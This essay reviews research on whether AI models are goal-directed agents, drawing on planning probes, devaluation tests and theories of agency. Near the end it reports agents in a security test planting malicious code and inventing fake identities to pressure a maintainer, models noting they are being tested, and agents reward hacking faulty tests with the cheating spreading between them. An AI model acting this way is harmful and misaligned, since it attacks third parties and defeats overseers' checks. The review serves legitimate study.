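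In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 sets of tasks, including coding and general knowledge as well as maths. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about 3 minutes. This length had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, though the uncertainty range for the doubling time was wide, from 167 to 691 days. The 3 minutes and the 40 aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the people were different. Ward and colleagues also attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning, which suggests that writing out the steps helps the models solve problems.

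Hidden reasoning seems to come largely from pretraining, the earliest stage of training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without writing out their steps, and that some changes in architecture helped too.

None of these results shows that models test options internally. A network may have learned a procedure that goes straight to the answer, just as a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 doesn't first consider 54 and reject it. To tell the difference, researchers would have to look inside the network for candidate answers that it represents and then drops, which is the kind of evidence that the recordings of place cells provide for rats. If models do test options this way, they are Popperian in much the way Dennett thought animals were, and their written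 output won't reveal which options they rejected.

### Creatures or scissors?

All of this assumes that a language model is the sort of thing that belongs on the tower. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models should be seen less as agents than as technologies like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A market price sums up a great deal of information about supply and demand without anyone having to understand it all, and a large model does something similar for text and images. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. On this view, the model would be a tool used by a creature on Dennett's tower, as a pair of scissors is.

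The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the paper's co-authors, was blunter in a blog post (Shalizi, 2025). He defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes between minds, and he considers language models a new form of information retrieval more than minds. Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in a May 2026 paper, according to oook.info's *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

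Dennett had a similar division of labour in mind, according to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). In its account of his talk, AI systems would generate candidate solutions, and people would evaluate them and choose.

Farrell and colleagues don't think agency requires being alive, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't have it. They argue that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. In 2025 they judged that AI systems were very far from doing this, and that making large models bigger wouldn't change that.

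The first of these requirements no longer seems a good reason to exclude current systems. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes systems that use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents, often on open-ended tasks. An agent that runs a program, sees it fail and rewrites it acts on something outside itself and responds to the result. It also does both jobs that Dennett wanted to divide between machines and people. Pachocki says that reasoning models now carry out research projects. This would be difficult without forming and revising ideas about the subject, although the revisions are lost afterwards unless someone saves them or trains a model on them.

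Farrell and colleagues could reply that they were right about size, because today's agents aren't just bigger versions of the models they described. Developers have also added tools and much more reinforcement learning. That seems a fair defence of their prediction, but it doesn't support the claim that the resulting systems are technologies and not agents.

They also stress how much the models depend on people, including those who wrote the training text and the workers who rate the answers, and note that even models that reason in steps regularly start from a dialogue with a user. But a detective also learns the trade from others and starts from a client's request, and is still an agent. A schoolteacher passes on culture and is an agent too, so being a channel for culture doesn't rule out agency.

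Current agents meet the requirement about new goals least clearly. They set themselves many smaller goals, such as finding a missing file or getting a test to pass, but the overall task usually comes from a person. How much this counts against them depends on how new a goal has to be. A rat that presses a lever for food didn't choose to like food, and few of the other animals on Dennett's tower design their own goals either.

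## Can an AI system pass a devaluation test?

Some AI systems could probably pass a devaluation test, but knowing how developers trained a system isn't enough to tell whether it would. Researchers usually explain an animal's failure by model-free learning, in which the stored value of pressing a lever doesn't change when the food becomes unappealing. Developers train many AI systems with model-free algorithms too, but these systems won't necessarily fail, because the algorithm only adjusts a network's weights, and the resulting network may choose its actions in a quite different way.

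### Learning to plan without a model

In an early example, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in its own activity. They trained it on a long series of choices between two options that gave rewards with different probabilities. They then fixed the network's weights and gave it new pairs of options. It still tried both and settled on the better one, so it must have been learning through its activity.

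They also trained networks of this kind on a version of the two-step task, in which a planner and a simple model-free learner react differently to a win after an unusual transition. With their weights fixed, the networks reacted like planners. In the one network they analysed more closely, a model-based learner's predictions explained 89% of the variation in the surprise signals, while a model-free learner's predictions explained almost none.

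However, the networks had practised this task, so training would have favoured any rule that earned rewards. Akam and colleagues showed that such rules can produce choices that look like planning. Wang and colleagues looked at how the results of the last five trials affected each choice, and report that the pattern of effects rules out one model-free explanation. But choices alone can't easily show whether a network works out where each option leads.

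*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there permanently. The network learned from 250 million moves of model-free training, which means it was not given a model of how boxes move.

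The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the network's future moves from its internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the network seems to have computed much of this information.

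Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In a few examples, the network seemed to drop a blocked route and find a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the probes got better at predicting its later moves, as we would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

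A probe can also pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers tried changing the network's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the player normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity to mark the short route's squares as ones the player would never enter, and to point the player toward the long route. In other levels they did the same for a box's route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after random changes of about the same size.

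| Layer of the network altered | Player's route: planned change | Player's route: random change | Box's route: planned change | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the network's moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mostly from individual examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

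Even so, the Sokoban network would probably fail a devaluation test. It receives the board as input but not its reward, so after training it cannot detect that putting boxes on targets has become worthless. It would presumably keep planning effective routes for pushing boxes onto targets.

### A test for machines

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for AI agents and derive predictions for it, but they have not run it. An agent first earns rewards for its responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer, to see whether practice makes a difference. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. The agent gets no feedback during the final test, for the same reason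 that rats get no pellets during theirs.

Suppose an agent learns that a red door leads to a gold token and a blue door to a silver one, each worth a point. To devalue gold, the experimenter could then give the agent gold tokens that no longer earn points, with no doors in sight. If the agent knows that the red door leads to gold, it should now prefer the blue door.

The silent version needs some care with a language model because, in reinforcement learning, the score normally goes to the training algorithm and not into the model's context. The experimenter would have to show the model its tokens and points, or train it further with worthless tokens. Further training might make the model less likely to choose the red door for an unrelated reason, so the experimenter would need a control, like the rats that fall ill after eating a different food.

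Telling the model that the reward has lost its value is easier, but its training text probably includes a great deal about rewards and habits. The model may stop choosing the red door because a sensible person in a text would do so. If the training text also describes how heavily practiced rats keep pressing the lever, the model may likewise keep choosing the red door after long training. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation, since the model may only be continuing the kind of text it learned from.

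Schulz and Scheuber tried the idea on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a person who read the same texts would score. All three said they didn't know the study, and all predicted the direction and size of both changes. The questionnaire therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in a state like anxiety or just gave the answers that such texts make likely.

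That method works when the text is in the model's context. If training has changed the weights, they suggest a different control, the "told copy", which is the model from before training with the training examples or a description of them in its context. If the told copy also avoids the red door once gold is worthless, the result could have come from reading alone. If it doesn't, but has shown on another task that it can use such a description, then the training did something that the description didn't. They audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them, and found none that had used either control.

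How a subject learns something can matter even when the behaviour looks the same. In a 2004 experiment by Olsson and Phelps, people learned to fear a face by being shocked after seeing it, by watching someone else be shocked, or by being told that shocks would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could consciously see it. When it appeared too briefly for that, only the first two groups reacted.

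Whether a devaluation test needs the told copy depends on what we want to learn from it. Schulz and Scheuber want to know whether a machine shares a particular process with people, so they have to rule out extrapolation. If we only want to know whether an agent acts on what it knows about outcomes, where it picked up the ability seems less important. Someone who stops working for a currency after hearing that it has collapsed is acting for a goal, even if they have read about currency collapses before.

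But the trained agent, unlike the told copy, must remember for itself that the red door leads to gold. A good test would therefore tell it only that gold is worthless, with nothing in its context about which door leads to gold. If it then avoids only the red door, it must have stored the connection between that door and gold during training.

Failing the test would also be hard to interpret. Such failures may come from model-free habits, but Garrett et al. (2023) discuss a rival explanation, in which behaviour depends on what the subject infers about hidden causes. For example, an agent might infer that gold was worthless only in the phase without doors, and that the old rules apply again now that the doors are back. It would then keep choosing the red door because of a mistaken belief rather than out of habit.

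### Weak knowledge or strong habits?

Schulz and Scheuber apply their design to compulsivity, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. In a 2011 experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did, and knew less about which outcome each response earned. This could reflect weak goal-directed control or strong habits. The two explanations predict different results for an agent that ignores devaluation:

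| Test | If goal-directed control is weak | If habits are too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent ignores devaluation about equally after both | It ignores devaluation only after long training |
| Ask which outcome each response earns | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | It still ignores devaluation | It becomes sensitive to devaluation |

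Silencing the pathway is the most informative test because the agent reads the same text whether the pathway is active or silenced, so extrapolation from the text can't explain a difference. Yin and colleagues did something similar in rats by damaging a brain region that habits depend on.

In most current networks, though, researchers can't find a separate pathway to silence, because the representations are entangled. The design also can't distinguish the excess-habit account from the theory that habits grow by repetition alone, since both predict the same results here. If an agent matched the first column, this would show only that weak goal-directed control can produce compulsive behaviour in that agent. Researchers would still have to study patients to learn whether it does so in them.

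Schulz has already tested a related question, whether a model is affected by whether its actions make a difference. In each of 16 pairs, two copies of a small language model took the same actions and earned the same number of rewards, but the rewards depended on those actions for only one copy. In every pair, that copy later learned a new task faster. The experiment changed the link between action and reward, not the reward's value, so it is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation. It also measured later learning, so it doesn't show whether either copy would have stopped acting once its actions made no difference.

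### Effort, maps and drifting goals

Other researchers have measured what they call goal-directedness in language models without changing the value of an outcome. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as how far a model uses the abilities it has to reach a given goal:

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best result it could get with its actual abilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is a little off. Suppose towers built from random pairs average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm given how well it measures, and its towers actually average 16 cm. Its score is then 0.5.

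To find *R*\*, the researchers tested how well each model measured a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well every time. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

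A low score could mean that a model isn't trying very hard, but a high score doesn't rule out habit. A model that always measured each block ten times, whatever the measurements were for, could score very well. In a related task, a tower of blocks keeps falling down, and rebuilding it counts as a sign of goal-directedness, whereas in a devaluation test, continuing after the outcome has lost its value can be a sign of habit. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with counting measurements, because weaker models sometimes get stuck in a loop.

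One of their variations comes close to devaluation. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", and its performance got worse. The model may have valued the outcome less. But the test had no second outcome that kept its value, so the message may just have made the model less careful in general, much as illness can make a rat less active.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

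The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In a maze with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. This resembles the behavior of an animal that works for food it no longer wants, except that the key had never been useful in those mazes. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys lead to progress in games. A devaluation test would first let the model use a key to open doors, then remove the doors and compare the key with another object that was still useful.

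They also used probes to reconstruct the model's map of each grid. Only about 70% of cells in the reconstructed maps were correct, but 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if its map had been accurate. So an apparent failure to pursue a goal may often be a mistake about where things are. Some of these moves must fit the map by luck, since more than one direction can be right at once. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%), so some of the map errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

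Another probe could read some of the model's upcoming moves from its activity. It got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But unlike the Sokoban study, this study didn't establish that the plans caused the moves. In preliminary tests, the researchers could change what the model did only by altering all of its layers at once.

The closest of these experiments to a devaluation test is by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, who studied whether agents drift away from their goals. In a simulation, a language model managed an investment fund whose goal was to keep its companies' emissions low. Its instructions were to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions, at which point the action it had practised was no longer the right one.

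The researchers measured drift by comparing each agent with one that had pursued low emissions from the start. If the comparison agent put 80% of its available money into low-emission companies and the tested agent put in 60%, the score was 0.2. They also measured how many high-emission shares the tested agent failed to sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. All four models tested drifted more after longer profit phases, and they were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

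This resembles a habit that gets stronger with practice. One possible reason for the drift is that the original instruction was further back in the context. To test this, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single long filler message, and the agents mostly drifted much less. The researchers then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and the agents drifted more as the number of random strings increased.

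The random strings had served no goal and led to no reward, so copying them looks more like a habit formed by repetition than the effect of a stored value. If so, this fits the theory that habits form through repetition alone better than it fits model-free learning. But the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant.

The experiment differs from devaluation because the agent was following an instruction to change goals, and nothing it had learned about profits had become false. It also had to check the size of the fund to know when to switch, so it could fail by not noticing. It got new information throughout, whereas a rat gets no pellets during a devaluation test.

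### Does goal-directed mean model-based?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin starts from a much less demanding kind of agency. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he compares AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, with a system that plays Atari games. AlexNet's training supplies the right label for each picture, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. The game player's moves do affect what it sees next, and its training strengthens moves that lead to points later, even if they earn none immediately. Butlin argues that the game player, unlike AlexNet, is therefore an agent in a minimal sense.

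By the same reasoning, pretraining alone wouldn't make a language model an agent, because the model's guess doesn't affect the next word of the text. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could make it one.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can also do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This is plausible, because such a system chooses an action because of where it would lead. The Sokoban network is a difficult case, since it seems to search ahead without a separate model. If searching ahead is what matters, the network should probably count too.

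A devaluation test is designed to reveal differences in how systems choose their actions, which is why "goal-directed" can seem to mean just "model-based". Suppose one noughts and crosses player works out the possible replies to each move, while another looks up every position in a table. They could make exactly the same moves in every game. But if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first player can adapt as soon as it knows the new rule, while the second keeps making its old moves until someone changes the table.

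The two terms still don't mean the same thing. A successor representation can adjust to a change in the value of an outcome without searching ahead, and the Sokoban network seems to search ahead although its training was model-free. Some behavior is also neither goal-directed nor habitual. If someone had filled in the table at random, its moves wouldn't be habits, because neither reward nor repetition would have shaped them. Knowing that a training algorithm is model-free therefore does little to help predict how the trained system would behave in a devaluation test.

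### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the answer depends on how the observer describes the agent and its goal. A mouse that runs toward some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. If there is no cheese in the maze, every way of searching is equally good, so comparing the mouse with an ideal cheese-seeker can't show whether it wants cheese. If two mice compete, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

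Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues could handle some of these problems, because it accounts for what an agent can do. But someone still has to specify the goal. Looking inside the agent doesn't remove this difficulty, since researchers train probes on examples they have already classified as goal-directed or not.

Devaluation can help with the question about the cheese. If a mouse that has eaten its fill of cheese stops running for cheese but still runs for olives, it wasn't after just any food. Further tests could separate one sort of cheese from another. No series of tests will rule out every other description of the goal, so Rajcic and Søgaard seem right that there is no final answer to what the mouse "really" wants. That doesn't mean the observer decides whether the mouse runs less for cheese after eating its fill of it.

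The same approach could work for a coding agent that has learned to edit programs until they pass their tests. Its goal might be a working program or only passing tests. An experimenter could tell it that one test is out of date and will never be run again, then see whether the agent still changes the program to satisfy that test. The experimenter would have chosen the two goals to compare, but the agent's behaviour would help decide between them.

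## Which of Tomasello's stages do AI systems reach?

Current AI agents can use feedback to correct their actions and compare plans before acting, so they do much of what Tomasello's intentional agents do. They also catch some of their own mistakes, as his rational agents do. There is much less evidence that they hold themselves to standards they share with others.

Tomasello (2025) suggests in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* that people who want human-like AI could benefit from studying the sequence of agents that led to humans.

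That advice is about making AI more human-like, which isn't the same as making it more capable. Language models started with human language, so evolution's order isn't the only possible one. The comparison could still help developers find a missing layer of control. For example, if an agent keeps abandoning good plans because it never checks its progress, more training text may not be the best remedy.

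In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) distinguishes types of agent by how they regulate themselves, so a good result isn't enough to classify an AI system. Two programs might both book a train ticket, one by running a fixed script and the other by detecting that the first train is full and choosing another.

### Feedback and plans

A chatbot without tools gets no information about what happens after it answers unless the user reports back, while an agent with tools receives the results of its actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software around the model puts the goal, the available tools and any earlier results into the model's context. The model writes an action, such as running a program. The software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the software or the model ends it.

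Feedback control, which includes noticing and correcting mistakes, matters more as tasks get longer. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent that gets 98% of a cake recipe right but still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step of a 50-step task goes right 98% of the time, an agent that never corrects a mistake completes the task about 36% of the time, while one that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes completes it about 90% of the time.

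Much of the control in an AI agent lies outside the model. The surrounding software often determines which tools the model may use, what it remembers, and when it tries again or stops. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts such agents, in which prediction came first, with brains, in which prediction evolved to help control action. Small changes in how the software words a prompt or stores a memory can make the same model reliable or erratic.

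An agent can still qualify as goal-directed in Tomasello's sense if we count the software around the model as part of the agent, just as it seemed fair to count saved notes as part of its memory. But then the model and software reach a stage together, and the same model could reach different stages in different software.

Intentional agents also compare plans. Chai and Railton describe current AI agents as able to form, simulate and evaluate plans. In their example, an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket checks schedules, reads reviews and considers the user's tastes before paying. An agent that bought the first acceptable ticket might make the same purchase without comparing anything. An experimenter could distinguish the two by listing a mediocre film first and a much better one further down, much as researchers tempt babies with the wrong cloth.

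An agent that uses a method such as Tree of Thoughts clearly compares plans. The evidence is less direct when a model works without such a method. Arghal and colleagues' probe partly predicted a model's moves through a grid, but this didn't show that the model had weighed them against alternatives. The model's attraction to a useless key looks like the trouble babies have resisting impulses. AI systems can evidently be intentional agents, but it is harder to say how consistently any particular system is one.

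### Second thoughts

Reasoning models often revise a step in their working without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models can often find errors in their own output when asked to look, but never "realize" a mistake unprompted. Such a model would be like an ape that looked into the tubes only when a keeper told it to. Their claim no longer seems true of reasoning models, and they mention that developers now often build planning and self-evaluation into these models.

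However, written second thoughts may be justifications made up after the fact. Even a genuine doubt may have no effect, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure its blocks again but didn't. In Tomasello's model, the reflective tier supervises decisions, so a doubt that never changes a decision at best partly fits his description of that tier.

The experiment in which apes rechecked two boxes suggests a test that doesn't rely on what a model writes about itself. An agent could choose between two suppliers from a price list, then come across an invoice that either matches or contradicts the list. It could phone the supplier to check, at a small cost. An agent that monitors its decisions should phone more often when the invoice contradicts the list, even if nothing in its instructions or software prompts it to review its choice.

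Chai and Railton think that neural networks could, in principle, acquire models of themselves and use them to assess which of their internal processes tend to cause harm. They cite a control theory principle that an effective regulator needs a model of what it regulates. If this applies here, an agent needs some model of how it makes decisions to supervise them well. A neural network that checks its arithmetic may lack such a model and rely only on what it has learned about arithmetic.

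### Knowing a norm and being committed to it

Tomasello's socially normative agents must be committed to norms. A driver who is committed to the speed limit keeps to it even on an empty road, and if she is caught speeding she accepts that the complaint is fair. A driver who slows down only for cameras knows the limit but lacks this commitment, and a van with a speed limiter complies without any knowledge of the limit. AI systems clearly can comply as the van does, and they can explain a great many human norms and apply them to new cases.

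Developers also try to train models to follow norms. Barandiaran and Almendros describe Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written set of principles, then trains on the revised versions. The model thus practises applying a standard to itself. Children get most of their norms from adults, so it doesn't matter much that the model's standard came from a company. But a model could do well in such training either because it is committed to the principles or because it has learned which answers score well, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone.

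In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute set several models a cyber security challenge, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's finding that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The institute says no harm resulted.

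This was sophisticated behaviour by the standards of Tomasello's lower stages. Fake identities help only if a maintainer is more likely to approve code that several people seem to want. The model apparently used information about how other people make decisions to get its code approved, much as a subordinate chimpanzee uses what it knows about whether a rival can see the food. It may have learned the tactic from its training text, but it still had to apply it to this project.

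The institute replayed the scenario and reported the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

Mythos 5 evidently knew the norm and broke it, but people who speed do the same and may still have some commitment to the speed limit. It is more troubling that telling the model the target was real made no difference, since this should have made the norm against harming people apply more clearly. In the "daxing" experiments, how much three-year-olds protested did depend on whether the rule applied.

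Alternatively, the model may not have believed what it was told and may have taken the scenario for an exercise. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that the models were being tested. It is therefore hard to know how much of the improvement came from a stronger commitment and how much from a suspicion of being watched.

### Cheating that spreads

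Tomasello's norms belong to groups, so it also matters how agents behave together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so.

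Other agents worked in teams of 4 or 16. Before submitting, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether they had been accepted. The file was empty in the first round, so the agents had no example of cheating to follow, but 133 of 408 (33%) still cheated.

Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, not to being in a team. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated. Many agents seem to have followed the rule only as long as nothing suggested that cheating would work. Or the sentence may have confused them, just as an employee told both "don't do this" and "we accept whatever passes" might reasonably wonder which one the boss means.

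Once some agents cheated, others followed. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Seeing a teammate's cheat rejected did little to stop agents from cheating. If they were learning what works, a rejected cheat should have deterred them. They may have been partly copying whatever they saw, like the agents in the investment simulation that drifted further when their context contained more random strings.

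The three-year-olds in the daxing experiments corrected a rule-breaker, whereas most of these agents joined in. Joining in can also be a way to fit in with a group, as it is for people, but Tomasello's collective agency involves enforcing norms as well as conforming. An agent that told its teammate to stop, or reported the cheating even though this lowered its own score, would be much better evidence of a shared standard than one that merely didn't cheat.

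Researchers could also adapt the test in which one child gets her reward early. Two AI agents would begin a joint task, and one would reach its own target first. If that agent kept helping its partner, this alone wouldn't show much, because developers train models to be helpful. Researchers would need to compare it with how much the agent helps when it has made no agreement, as the experiment with children did.

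### Does an agent have to be alive?

Barandiaran and Almendros would say that none of these systems is an autonomous agent at any stage. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs to keep going.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of what it does, and doesn't just get pushed around.

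A bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane and internal chemicals, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it swims toward sugar and away from poison. A language model, however, depends on people to keep it running, its standards come from training, and it runs only when prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that tools and memory can bring it closer to meeting the third condition, but not the first two.

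Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, similarly argues that organisms manufacture themselves and that their first goal is to stay alive, which nobody had to give them. In his view, an algorithm may choose among tasks, but its goals ultimately come from a person. He would therefore like people to stop using the term "AI agent".

Functionalists reply that agency depends on what a system does, whatever its material or origin. Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that it is implausible to require a particular material, because this could exclude even an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a person. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that a machine that doesn't maintain itself doesn't function exactly like a person. The disagreement would then be about whether self-maintenance is one of the functions that matter for agency.

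Self-maintenance helps explain why things can be good or bad for a bacterium. It is less clear why an agent would need it to control its actions, since people often pursue goals that don't help them survive, and some that threaten their survival. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this, because they think norms can also come from a self-sustaining network of habits, such as the identity of a philosopher who struggles to write a paper properly. They think a language model has no such network, because using the model doesn't change it. This is less clear now that agents can save notes and models can be trained on records of what earlier agents did.

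The living-system view also conflicts with Tomasello's over simple organisms. Jaeger counts a bacterium as an agent, but Tomasello doesn't count even a nematode as one. Tomasello requires a kind of control that not all living things have, and we can investigate whether a machine has it.

Part of this dispute is about words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that whether "agent" is a misnomer for systems without intrinsic goals largely depends on how thick a notion of agency one has. But Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous and ill-defined problems. Current agents often work on open-ended tasks, which counts against this claim. Mythos 5 also came up with the subgoal of inventing supporters for its code, though Jaeger could fairly point out that the institute set the challenge.

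### Stages or separate dimensions?

An agent that can explain a norm, plan around it and then ignore it is awkward to place on a single scale. The alternative is to give each system a profile. Chai and Railton's profile has seven capacities, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions. The two overlap less than one might expect:

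| Chai and Railton | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|
| Representation of the environment, oneself and possible actions | Partly under efficacy, which includes perceiving the environment |
| Goal-directedness | Goal complexity |
| Expectation: assigning values to possible actions | No separate dimension |
| Decision-making | No separate dimension |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Partly under goal complexity, which includes planning |
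| Learning from feedback | No separate dimension |
| Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Not among the seven | Efficacy: how much the agent can affect its environment |
| Not among the seven, though they discuss specialists and generalists | Generality |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to know how much oversight an agent needs, so their list emphasizes what the agent can affect. They contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions. Both could use the same model, with the same ability to represent markets and learn from mistakes. Chai and Railton's list better describes what goes on inside an agent, so it is more useful for comparing the agent with an animal.

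Neither list has a dimension for norms. Chai and Railton mention self-regulation in light of norms, but as one of several further capacities of more sophisticated agents. Mythos 5 could therefore score well on all seven of their capacities, and its profile would still omit what went wrong in the institute's test. Tomasello's top stage at least draws attention to that problem, because it concerns norms.

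A sequence, unlike a profile, also lets us infer the lower capacities from a higher one. If each of Chai and Railton's seven capacities is either present or absent, there are 128 possible profiles. If the seven were nested stages, only 8 would be possible, and an agent with the highest capacity would have to have the other six. A sequence is therefore more useful if it is true, and much easier to refute.

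Some capacities depend on others, so real profiles fall between a nested sequence and full independence. Chai and Railton define expectation as combining representation and goal-directedness, so an agent can't have it without both. That requirement alone reduces the 128 profiles to 80. Dung proposes five dimensions and argues that an agent needs at least minimal goal-directedness to have any of the other four, which are conceptually independent of one another. This allows 17 of the 32 possible combinations, where a nested sequence would allow 6. A single dimension can also contain stages. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity, an agent at the top level can do everything agents at the lower levels can and also generate its own goals.

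Profiles seem the safer choice for AI systems, because having a higher tier doesn't reliably indicate having the lower ones. A chatbot without tools can criticise its own plan, which resembles Tomasello's reflective tier, but it can't carry out the plan and correct it using feedback. Tomasello could reply that a reflective tier has to supervise decisions about action, so criticism that controls nothing doesn't count. That would preserve the nesting, but anyone using the inference from higher to lower tiers would first have to show that the criticism controls what the system does, and doing so would already test the lower tiers.
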